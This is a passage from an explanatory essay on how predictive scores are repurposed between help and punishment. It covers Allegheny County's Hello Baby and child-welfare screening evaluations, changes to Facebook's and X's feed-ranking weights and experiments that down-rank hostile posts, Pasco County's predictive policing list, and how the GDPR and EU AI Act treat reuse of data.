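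A smaller racial gap does not resolve the objection about poverty. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that poverty causes maltreatment, so even an accurate score will send investigators disproportionately to poor families. Parents, lawyers and social workers in discussion groups described by the county said the money spent on such models would do more good if it went to families. The county considered the groups' concerns unjustified and pointed out that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. But the participants' argument about money fits the evidence about poverty quite well. In practice, though, scrapping a score would free up little money, because it costs little to run.

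### A score for every newborn

Allegheny County started Hello Baby to reach families that better screening of reports could not. Between 2009 and 2016, almost 80 percent of the county's deaths and near-deaths from abuse or neglect involved children under three. In about half of these cases, nobody had reported the family beforehand, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2023).

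New mothers learn in hospital that the county will use its records to see whether they qualify for extra help, and they can return a postcard to opt out. Six weeks after the birth, the county computes a score for families who have not opted out. Everyone can use a helpline and a text-message service staffed by volunteer mentors. The score determines which families outreach workers also contact.

| Score | What the family is offered |
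|---|---|
| 1–16 | The services open to everyone |
| 17–18 | Help from a neighbourhood family centre, such as home visits, parenting advice, legal help, nappies and formula |
| 19–20 | A team that may include a parent with similar experience, a social worker and a therapist, with faster access to childcare, housing help and treatment |

According to Lysy's *Hello Baby*, a retelling of a federal evaluation, families in difficulty could also get emergency money for rent or childcare, and some received cooked meals twice a week for six weeks.

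*Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built from 52,520 births between 2012 and 2015. The model estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home because of maltreatment before turning three. Its inputs include child-protection, homelessness and criminal-justice records. The researchers left out health records because the county has them only for people whose care the government pays for. Including them would have given poorer families longer files than richer families with the same illnesses.

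They tested the model on 13,155 births they had not used to train it. In 93 percent of random pairs of one child whom a court later removed from home and one who stayed, the removed child had the higher score. The table converts the results for the top 5 percent of scores into numbers per 1,000 newborns.

| | Removed by age three | Not removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 percent of scores | 10 | 40 | 50 |
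| Everyone else | 8 | 942 | 950 |
| Total | 18 | 982 | 1,000 |

Removal is so rare that even a very accurate model is wrong about four in five of the families it puts in the top group. Of the children flagged, 20 percent were removed, and 54 percent of removals had been flagged. (The paper calls these figures "recall" and "precision" respectively, which reverses the usual meanings.) The county originally kept its most intensive help for families scoring 20, the top 5 percent. It later included families scoring 19, who must be less likely on average to lose a child.

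For these families, a false positive means phone calls and visits they may not need, whereas an AFST false positive can trigger an investigation whose findings could lead a court to take the children.

The model is less effective at predicting the tragedies that prompted the programme. Children in the top 5 percent were 5.5 times as likely as others to die or nearly die from violence, accident or maltreatment, but the published rates imply that this group included only about 21 of the 93 such cases. Choosing mothers by poverty or by age would have found even fewer. Any model of this kind has difficulty finding families with few records, so services open to everyone matter.

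Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) lists fathers, family-court judges and civil-rights groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union among those the county consulted before the launch. The county also commissioned ethical reviews from Deborah Daro of the University of Chicago and Michael Veale of the Alan Turing Institute, and published them with its replies. But the department's *What is Hello Baby?* notes that one of the reviews dates from early 2019 and that the programme has changed since. For example, the county added another algorithm in October 2023 so that it could score families as soon as a hospital referred them.

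### Fewer investigations, but no fewer removals

At a conference in January 2026, evaluators reported "strong evidence" that Hello Baby had reduced investigations. In *Hello Baby*, Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026) compared babies born in the county after the programme began with those born in earlier years. First investigations within a year of birth became less common, as did substantiated ones, in which investigators found maltreatment. Both declines were statistically significant. First placements in foster care did not fall significantly.

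The evaluators counted all babies, including those whose parents declined help. Counting only families who accepted help could have biased the results, because those parents may differ from parents who refuse it. But there was no randomised control group. Hello Baby also started during the pandemic, which reduced reports to child-protection agencies in many places, and the county has expanded other services for families. Huhr and colleagues accept that the improvement would have to last before they could make a stronger claim about its cause.

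We can use the number of families who joined Hello Baby to estimate how much it could have achieved. By 2023, outreach workers had reached 79 percent of families in the top tier and 66 percent in the middle tier, according to Lery and Benatar's companion paper, *Hello Baby* (2026). Of the families they reached, 41 percent in the top tier and 22 percent in the middle tier enrolled, or about 32 percent of all top-tier families and 15 percent of all middle-tier families. Only about a third of those who enrolled used further services, mainly case management and help with basic needs.

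Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby* (2024), a presentation by the evaluation team, shows where investigations were concentrated. Among babies born in 2021 whose first recorded event after birth was an investigation, 27 percent were in the top tier and 42 percent in the middle one. If enrolling had prevented every investigation, the 2023 enrolment rates would imply a fall of about

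0.27 × 0.32 + 0.42 × 0.15 ≈ 0.15

or 15 percent. The real effect of enrolling must have been smaller, since no programme prevents every investigation. A much larger fall would therefore need another explanation, such as the pandemic or the contact that outreach workers had with families who did not enrol.

A fall in investigations does not prove that children are safer, because an investigation is also something the county does. Parents may be coping better, or people who once called the child-protection hotline may now call Hello Baby instead. The county wants both to happen, and a family that gets help without an investigation is probably better off. But the fall would be harmful if some of the missing investigations would have uncovered abuse. The fall in substantiated cases cannot rule this out, because investigators can substantiate only the cases they investigate.

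The result for placements is disappointing, because the score predicts removal. Placements in the first year of life are rare, so the evaluation could have missed a modest effect. The help may also be too weak for the families with the greatest problems. Parents with an addiction, no home and a violent partner may need much more than a weekly visit. Vaithianathan and colleagues warn that the case for using their model depends on prevention working for families at extremely high risk, and they quote a review that found almost no rigorous evaluation of help for such complicated cases.

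The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) lists Hello Baby first among the programmes the county credits with reducing placements. The evaluation does not support that claim. When the plan was published, 3,166 families were taking part, so the programme had become large enough for a more demanding test.

### Does an offer of help extend surveillance?

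Critics of predictive scores can object that Hello Baby flags many of the same families as the AFST, but earlier. A mother who has been in jail may get a high score before anyone has expressed concern about her baby. Parents exhausted after a birth may not read the postcard that would let them opt out. Some participants in the discussion groups thought predictive models in child welfare widened surveillance and strengthened an agency that punishes families instead of supporting them.

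As in the example of the two districts, any bias in the records remains when the score is used to offer help. If the authorities have been too quick to take children from poor or Black families, Hello Baby will make extra offers of help to similar families. That does little harm, provided the offer does not lead to an investigation.

An offer of help could sometimes lead to an investigation, because a home visitor may see signs of abuse and many professionals who work with children are legally required to report their suspicions. If Hello Baby had mainly been another way of watching families, investigations should have risen. The evaluation found that they fell, which is somewhat reassuring, although its comparison with earlier years is weak evidence on this question too.

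The county's main safeguard is to separate the programme from child protection. *Hello Baby*, from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes the programme as "unaffiliated with child protective services". Community organisations contact the families, who must consent before enrolling. Contracts govern what the organisations share with the county, and some organisations share only data without names. One partner told the federal evaluators that it did not want families to see it as part of the county or of child welfare.

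The separation is incomplete, however, because the same department runs Hello Baby and child protection, and both scores use its data warehouse. Child-protection staff can also refer families to Hello Baby, which is harmless if it gets them help. Parents have more reason to worry about information passing from Hello Baby to child protection. The AFST score depends partly on a family's dealings with county services, so a parent might reasonably ask whether accepting help could raise a later screening score.

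### Was the investigative use harmful?

If screening scores harm families, Hello Baby looks like a remedy. But the best experiment on a screening score found that it protected children.

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a risk score in a large Colorado county. The score was similar to the AFST and came from the same research group. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of households, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years, and the software showed no score for the other half. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children.

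The researchers then looked at statewide hospital records. This gives the trial a great advantage over the Hello Baby evaluation, because the agency's decisions do not determine whether a child goes to hospital with an injury. The main measure was an index of six kinds of hospital visit often associated with maltreatment, including injuries, drug exposure and emergencies that good care might have prevented.

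| | Effect of showing the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Index of harm | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Admissions with an injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment | −16% | 0.585 |

Children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, so the effect is about a ninth of that difference. That is a worthwhile gain for something so cheap, but the evidence is not overwhelming. The p-value for the index is just below 0.05, and the researchers had chosen the index's six components in advance but not how to combine them. The effects on all six were in the right direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

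The results on race are weaker. Harm fell more among Black, Hispanic and low-income children than among others, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills traced to a software error. Workers without the score were far more likely to investigate Black children at low predicted risk than other children at similar risk, and this gap nearly vanished when workers had the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, so this result needs repeating elsewhere.

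Workers investigated more of the children who later turned out to be in danger and fewer of those who did not. Surprisingly, they did not investigate more children with high scores, or more children overall. The notes from their meetings suggest why. The score summarised a family's history, which left workers more time to discuss what had changed, such as a new adult in the home. Many high-scoring children already had an open case or had recently been investigated, so another investigation might have done little good. The workers seem to have considered the treatment effect of an investigation, which the score did not estimate.

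### When staff disregard the score

A study in another Colorado county found that workers rarely changed their minds because of a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which Douglas County workers discussed 207 reports. Some teams had access to a score, and the researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

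In one of them, workers had planned not to investigate an unclear report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, they looked again at cuts that nobody could explain with confidence. In the other, a score of 20 led workers to decide that someone should talk to a family about alleged sexual abuse, even though the child already had an open case.

Workers usually welcomed scores they agreed with and found reasons to discount the others. They learned little from scores in the middle, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a high score contradicted their decision, they often said that the model relied too much on old problems or did not account for the latest report. The second objection was correct, since the model did not use the new allegation at all. But accepting only the scores they agreed with would also have kept workers from catching their own mistakes.

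The timing of the score may help explain the contrast with the trial. In Douglas County, teams were supposed to look at the score after they had discussed the case and reached an initial decision. In the trial, teams saw it before their main discussion, when it could still influence what they talked about. The transcripts show how people reasoned, but not what happened to the children. They also date from soon after the tool was introduced, and workers knew that researchers were recording them.

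Allegheny's automatic default for high scores, which neither Colorado county had, probably gives the AFST more influence. Some evidence suggests that Allegheny's screeners do not follow the AFST blindly. When a technical fault produced wrong scores, their decisions matched the correct scores better than the wrong ones they saw.

### Two kinds of benefit

A newer experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether an investigative score has helped. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and no evidence that racial disparities grew. But children who have left home are less exposed to whatever prompted the original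 report, so some of the fall may reflect the extra placements. The fall also doesn't show whether those children were better off in foster care.

Eiermann (2024) found in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* that risk tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1 percent across 121 counties in eight states. The reductions were concentrated among lower-risk, Hispanic and Black children. This pattern does not fit the fear that such tools generally increase intervention in minority families, but the small effect also gives little support to the boldest claims about their benefits.

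So far, the investigative scores have a better record than Hello Baby. Randomised trials support them, and one found fewer injuries among children. Hello Baby has only been compared with earlier years, and it has no proven effect on children's health or on placements. Using a score to offer help instead of to investigate has made false positives less harmful, but nobody has shown that it does more to protect children.

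The trials compared decisions made with a score to decisions made without one, and the county still investigated many families in both groups, so the results don't show that investigations themselves are justified. Someone who thinks most investigations do more harm than good could accept every result and still want the county to replace investigations with voluntary help. None of the trials tested that alternative or measured how an unnecessary investigation affects a parent.

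Allegheny County could learn more about how well its offers of help work without withholding help from anyone who now gets it. Outreach workers try to contact parents who score 17, but those who score 16 get only the services open to everyone. Researchers could compare families just above and just below that cutoff, as they did with Wisconsin's dropout warnings, and use hospital records to see which group's children had fewer injuries.

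## What happened when social media feeds were given a new objective?

In Chicago and Allegheny County, the supportive programmes reached different people from the punitive ones, so it is hard to tell how much the change of purpose mattered. A social media company can change its feed's objective while its users, data and staff stay the same. It can also compare the old and new versions by showing them to randomly chosen users.

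A feed scores posts instead of people, although each score depends on who is looking. When someone opens the app, the company's models predict how likely that person is to like each available post, comment on it, share it and so on. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, explained how Facebook does this. In a simplified version of the formula that Social Media Today quotes from Facebook's explanation, the value of a post to one person is

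V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

where each Y is the predicted chance of one kind of reaction, and each w is the weight that the company gives to that reaction. Posts with the highest V go to the top of the feed.

Suppose the models make these predictions about how one user will react to two posts.

| | Friend's holiday photo | Article attacking a politician |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 40% | 10% |
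| Chance of an emoji reaction | 2% | 6% |
| Chance of a comment | 2% | 5% |
| Score if the weights are 1, 1 and 1 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Score if the weights are 1, 5 and 30 | 1.10 | 1.90 |

Switching from equal weights to the other weights replaces the photo with the article in first place. The predictions do not change, so the company does not need to retrain any model or collect new data. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, platforms adjust their weights frequently.

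X (2026) has published code for its main feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's analysis of the code, counts about sixty predictions for every post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and a report to the moderators −234. The weights apply to predictions about a particular viewer, not to reactions the post has already received, so the people who concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes were mistaken. A 0.1 percent chance that the viewer will report a post lowers its score by 0.234, slightly more than the 0.2 it gains from a 40 percent chance of a like.

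### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that start conversations, especially between friends and relatives. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, gave the example of a friend asking for advice. He warned publishers and businesses that people would see fewer of their posts.

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said research had shown that interacting with other people was better for users' well-being than passively watching videos. He expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result. But the company had a less public motive, according to internal documents described in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company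 feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

Facebook measured its success in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to KEYT, an internal research note from November 2019 credited the new metric with quickly helping to solve the engagement problem. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users felt that their feeds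 had got worse.

That autumn, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's videos and its articles about animals and self-care had trouble reaching anyone. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

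Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50 to 80 percent because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

Peretti had a business reason to complain about the ranking, since BuzzFeed had lost 13 percent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and political parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. It is also unclear how much the ranking changed public debate. A security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 percent over 15 months, but those months followed violent clashes over Catalan independence, which could also explain the rise.

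Facebook's own tests are better evidence because they measured the effects of changing the ranking. One part of the new formula boosted posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false information. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

Facebook also reconsidered the weight it gave to anger. The Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that Facebook had treated emoji reactions as five times as valuable as likes since 2017. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less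 graphic violence, and were just as active as before, according to Nieman Lab's summary of the article (2021).

The Cato Institute objects that Facebook gave every emoji reaction the same extra weight, and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The formula therefore did much more to promote posts that people loved than posts that angered them, so Cato is right to dispute the idea that Facebook set out to reward anger. But the extra weight still raised infuriating posts above others that people merely liked, and removing it improved the feed with no apparent downside.

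Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that a Facebook spokesperson said the aim had been to encourage conversations between family and friends, and denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions". The company was right that some of those divisions had been growing for decades, but it did not address its data scientists' narrower claim that the new ranking made outrage more successful. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

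### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law describes what seems to have gone wrong. A measure that tracks a goal tends to become less reliable when people use it to make decisions. Before 2018, a long comment thread may have been a reasonable sign that friends were having a conversation. But a feed that ranks posts by expected comments also promotes the fiercest arguments, and publishers who depend on the feed learn to start more of them.

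Suppose the Polish party published ten posts a week, and each positive post drew 20 friendly comments while each negative post drew 60 hostile ones.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | 5 | 2 |
| Negative posts | 5 | 8 |
| Friendly comments | 100 | 40 |
| Hostile comments | 300 | 480 |
| All comments | 400 | 520 |

Total comments rise by 30 percent, but friendly comments fall by 60 percent. A team that looked only at the total would conclude that the party's page had become more sociable.

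The care-management score failed for a different reason. Cost was a biased measure of illness from the start, and patients were not changing their behaviour to get a higher score. Once the hospital's researchers had found a better target, they could expect it to remain better for some time. A social media company, by contrast, has to assume that publishers will adapt to whatever it rewards next. Lars Backstrom, the Facebook vice president in charge of ranking, accepted that people would exploit the formula, "like any optimization", and said the company had a team to track down the problems.

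Facebook had also chosen a measure that suited both its business and its stated aim. If comments had fallen while friends became closer, the company would have counted the change as a failure.

### Ranking by what users say they want

An alternative is to ask people which posts they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tried this with 806 users of Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the personalised feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

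The engagement feed's tweets were angrier than the chronological feed's (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile towards readers' political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations). Its political tweets also left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Readers liked the engagement feed's tweets very slightly more overall, but liked its political tweets less. So engagement was a poor guide to what people wanted to see, at least in politics.

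The researchers built a third feed from each person's answers. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, and they were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement feed.

However, the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets that readers wanted to see less of, namely those by the other side and those that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Compared with the engagement feed, the new feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

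When several tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues favored those without hostility towards opponents, instead of choosing at random. This small change greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

The feed based on users' answers was simulated, so nobody scrolled through it, and its tweets came from a pool of only about twenty. Twitter's algorithm had picked half of that pool, so it may have contained few polite tweets from opponents. A real platform could choose from many more tweets, but it would have to predict most users' answers, because few people will rate every post they see.

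### Moving hostile posts down the feed

The next experiment altered people's real feeds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer before the presidential election. Each installed a browser extension that could reorder the feed without X's cooperation. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile.

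The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. The first group saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts than its control group, and the second saw 23 percent more.

The researchers measured affective polarisation (dislike of people who support the other party) by asking participants to rate those people from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ratings rose by 2.1 points among participants who saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 points among those who saw more. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares the 2.1-point rise to about three years of change in the American population.

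That comparison makes a small effect sound large. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but their emotions showed no clear difference when the researchers asked again after the experiment. Still, the two groups moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, as we would expect if hostile posts make people more hostile. About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

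Earlier experiments with Facebook and Instagram had found no effect on polarisation from showing posts in chronological order, reducing reshares or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. Those changes were less direct. For example, a chronological feed can still be full of attacks if the people someone follows write them.

### Five new rankings over six months

A one-week study during one election campaign cannot show whether such an effect lasts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025, using a browser extension that changed what they saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. Three of the rankings came from a competition among researchers.

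| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No clear change |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | No clear change |
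| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | No clear change |
| Add news | Added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

Averaged over all five, the polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from about the 50th to the 49th percentile. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because people became cooler towards their own side. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

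The study found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, especially those who received extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. News can be upsetting, and these rankings sometimes replaced posts that people had valued.

With ten main outcomes, one or two small effects could appear by chance. The estimates for polarisation were negative for all five rankings, which is some evidence that the effect is real, though weaker evidence than five separate studies would provide, because every ranking was compared with the same control group. The result is also close to that of Piccardi and colleagues. Together, the two experiments make it likely that a feed's objective has a small effect on how people feel about their opponents.

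The effect might be larger if a platform made the change itself. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Stray and colleagues also expect that if platforms rewarded constructive posts, politicians and journalists would write more of them.

Only a few thousand people used these five rankings, so nobody wrote posts to score well in them. The experiments have therefore tested the new objectives only in the conditions that favour them most. If a large platform adopted one of these rankings, Facebook's experience suggests that publishers would quickly learn what its language model scored as compassionate or curious, and might add a few kind words to the same attacks.

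Another experiment changed whose posts people saw. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* randomly assigned 2,000 politically committed Americans to one of three feeds on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, for eight weeks in 2024. The first ranked posts by engagement, the second showed posts chronologically, and the third gave less weight to politically extreme users. According to Northwestern University (2026), people with the third feed saw less toxic content than those with the engagement feed, and judged more accurately how acceptable other users found such content. After the election, they also said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

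### Would a company accept less engagement?

The new rankings reduced engagement only slightly in these experiments, and sometimes increased it. In the six-month study, people spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. On Bluesky, ranking by engagement did not significantly increase how much people posted, liked or shared.

The evidence from X is mixed. Piccardi and colleagues at first reported no significant change in time spent or in the rates of likes and reposts. But in the version published in Science in 2025, according to ScienceBlog, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, although they reacted to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw. Even a small drop in use may matter to a company that sells advertising.

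Facebook's decisions fit this pattern. It removed the weight on anger, which did not reduce users' activity. In April 2020, its integrity team proposed weakening the boost for long chains of reshares on all posts, as Facebook was doing for civic and health information. Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but an employee who had briefed him wrote that the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a loss of the interactions that the 2018 formula was built to produce. Those interactions were supposed to represent users' well-being, so Facebook was prepared to reject a change that might have improved well-being in order to keep its measure of it high.

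In 2018, Facebook accepted that people would spend less time on the site, but it expected more comments in return and worried that users would leave if nothing changed. A company can give up one kind of engagement to protect another without putting its users' interests first.

X recently made a change that resembles Facebook's. In August 2026, 404 Media reported on a study that found X's feed put engagement above all else and showed self-identified Democrats more posts designed to provoke anger. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that this was no longer true. He said the main cause had been the prediction of replies, because angry replies led people to see more of the same content. X had therefore given predicted replies 15 times more weight when a friend had written the post, which he said had greatly reduced the problem (Engadget, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait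 that disproportionately impacts Democrats*).

The published code shows a smaller change. It raises the weight on a reply from 5 to 20, but only for original posts by people who follow each other. This helps friends' posts compete with strangers' provocations, but it also rewards friends for starting arguments. X has published no experiment showing whether anger fell as much as Bier said. Outside researchers can test a new ranking with a browser extension, but only the company can give it to everyone or decide how much engagement it is willing to lose. Kasy is concerned about this kind of control over objectives.

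## What keeps an organisation to the new purpose?

X can change its feed's weights again, and an organisation that uses a score to help people can go back to using it against them. Suppose the landlord who offered debt advice sells the building. The new owner gets the score, the list of 100 flagged tenants and the adviser's notes, and can refuse to renew those tenants' leases without retraining the model. The tenants who accepted help are then worse off than those who ignored it, because they told the adviser about debts no landlord would otherwise have known about.

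The possibility of this can deter people from accepting advice. With the earlier figures, advice is worth $150 on average to a flagged tenant (0.4 × $500 − $50), while losing a home costs $5,000. A tenant who sees more than a 3 percent chance (150/5,000) that accepting will lead to eviction should therefore decline.

### Pasco County's list of schoolchildren

Schools in Pasco County, Florida, tracked grades and attendance partly to find pupils who needed extra help, much as Wisconsin's schools did. The county sheriff's office used the same kinds of records to list children who might become criminals, without their parents' knowledge. One D in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter, or being the victim of a crime could mark a child as "at risk", according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program*. The Tampa Bay Times, which exposed the list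 in 2020, reported that the list had about 420 names and also drew on child-welfare records.

The office said it used this list to offer children support. But it also kept a second list, of "prolific offenders", many of them under 18, and treated their families punitively. *Case Closed* (2024), by Wilson of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represented some of the families, describes how deputies visited them repeatedly and looked for reasons to fine them, such as long grass or a missing house number. One deputy wrote in an email that the aim was to make them "move away or go to prison". Another boasted in a performance review of helping to evict people from thirteen addresses. One father told FOX 13 (*Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*) that deputies had come to his home hundreds of times in a year and arrested his son 16 times.

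Four residents sued in 2021. In December 2024, just before the trial, the sheriff admitted that the visits had violated the US Constitution in three ways. Deputies had gone beyond the ordinary right to knock on someone's door (the Fourth Amendment), interfered with family relationships (the First) and denied people due process (the Fourteenth). The sheriff promised never to restart the programme, and a federal court can enforce that promise. The residents also received $105,000. The money came from a shared fund run by the state's sheriffs' association, according to *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*, so the payment is a weak deterrent.

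The admissions concerned what deputies did at people's homes and did not settle whether a sheriff may use school records to predict which children will commit crimes. The US Justice Department reached a separate agreement with the school district about the treatment of pupils with disabilities, but the Southern Poverty Law Center's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement* points out that this agreement did not directly address the sheriff's programme.

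### When may a European organisation reuse data?

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must say why it is collecting personal data, and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. This principle is called purpose limitation. The regulation lists five things to consider when deciding whether a new purpose is compatible. The table applies them to a landlord who wants to use the debt adviser's notes to decide whose lease to renew.

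| What to consider | The adviser's notes |
|---|---|
| The link between the two purposes | Both concern rent, but one is to keep tenants housed and the other is to remove them |
| The context in which people gave the data | In confidence, to someone offering help |
| How sensitive the data are | Debts, and perhaps illness or divorce |
| The possible consequences for people | Losing their home |
| Safeguards, such as removing names | Of little use, since the landlord has to know whose lease to refuse |

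This use would almost certainly fail the test. Using records of late payment to offer advice would be much more likely to pass, because the consequences are mild. The test therefore tends to favour supportive reuse over punitive reuse, although it mentions neither.

The test for whether data can be reused for a new purpose has two large gaps. First, the organisation that wants to reuse the data makes the first judgment itself, and people may not find out if it gets the answer wrong. Second, an organisation can skip the test if the people concerned consent, or if a law permits the new use for an aim such as preventing crime. Such a law has to be necessary and proportionate, but a government that wants to search a support database for suspects can try to pass one, which a landlord cannot. Police forces also come under a separate directive with looser rules on reuse.

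### What the AI Act bans, and when its duties begin

The EU's AI Act regulates systems largely by their "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Its list of high-risk purposes includes many uses in education, hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and the courts. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their training data and make human oversight possible. Many public bodies that use them must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights.

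An organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If a council buys software that forecasts demand for debt advice and adapts it to decide whose benefits to cut, the council must meet the requirements as if it had built the system. The original provider normally has to supply documents, explain known weaknesses and allow testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out amendments made that year, under which the provider need not cooperate if it clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The council would then be responsible for a system it might be unable to inspect.

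These rules do not distinguish between helping people and punishing them. The entry for public benefits covers systems that decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim them. An agency that switched its system from granting benefits to reclaiming them, or the reverse, might need a new assessment, but the system would stay in the same legal category.

The Act's ban on social scoring comes closer to the distinction. It prohibits AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban also applies if the bad treatment is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Sending deputies to a child's home because of school absences seems to meet both conditions, whereas offering the child a tutor would not count as bad treatment. The Act separately bans using only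 a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime.

However, the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. A lawyer for the Pasco families called the sheriff's algorithm a "glorified Excel spreadsheet", and a rule that labels a child "at risk" for a single D can be applied without AI.

Most of the duties have also yet to begin.

| Rule | Applies from |
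|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring and on predicting crime from profiles alone | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for the listed high-risk uses, including for organisations that change a system's purpose | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for public authorities' systems already in use by then | 2 August 2030 |

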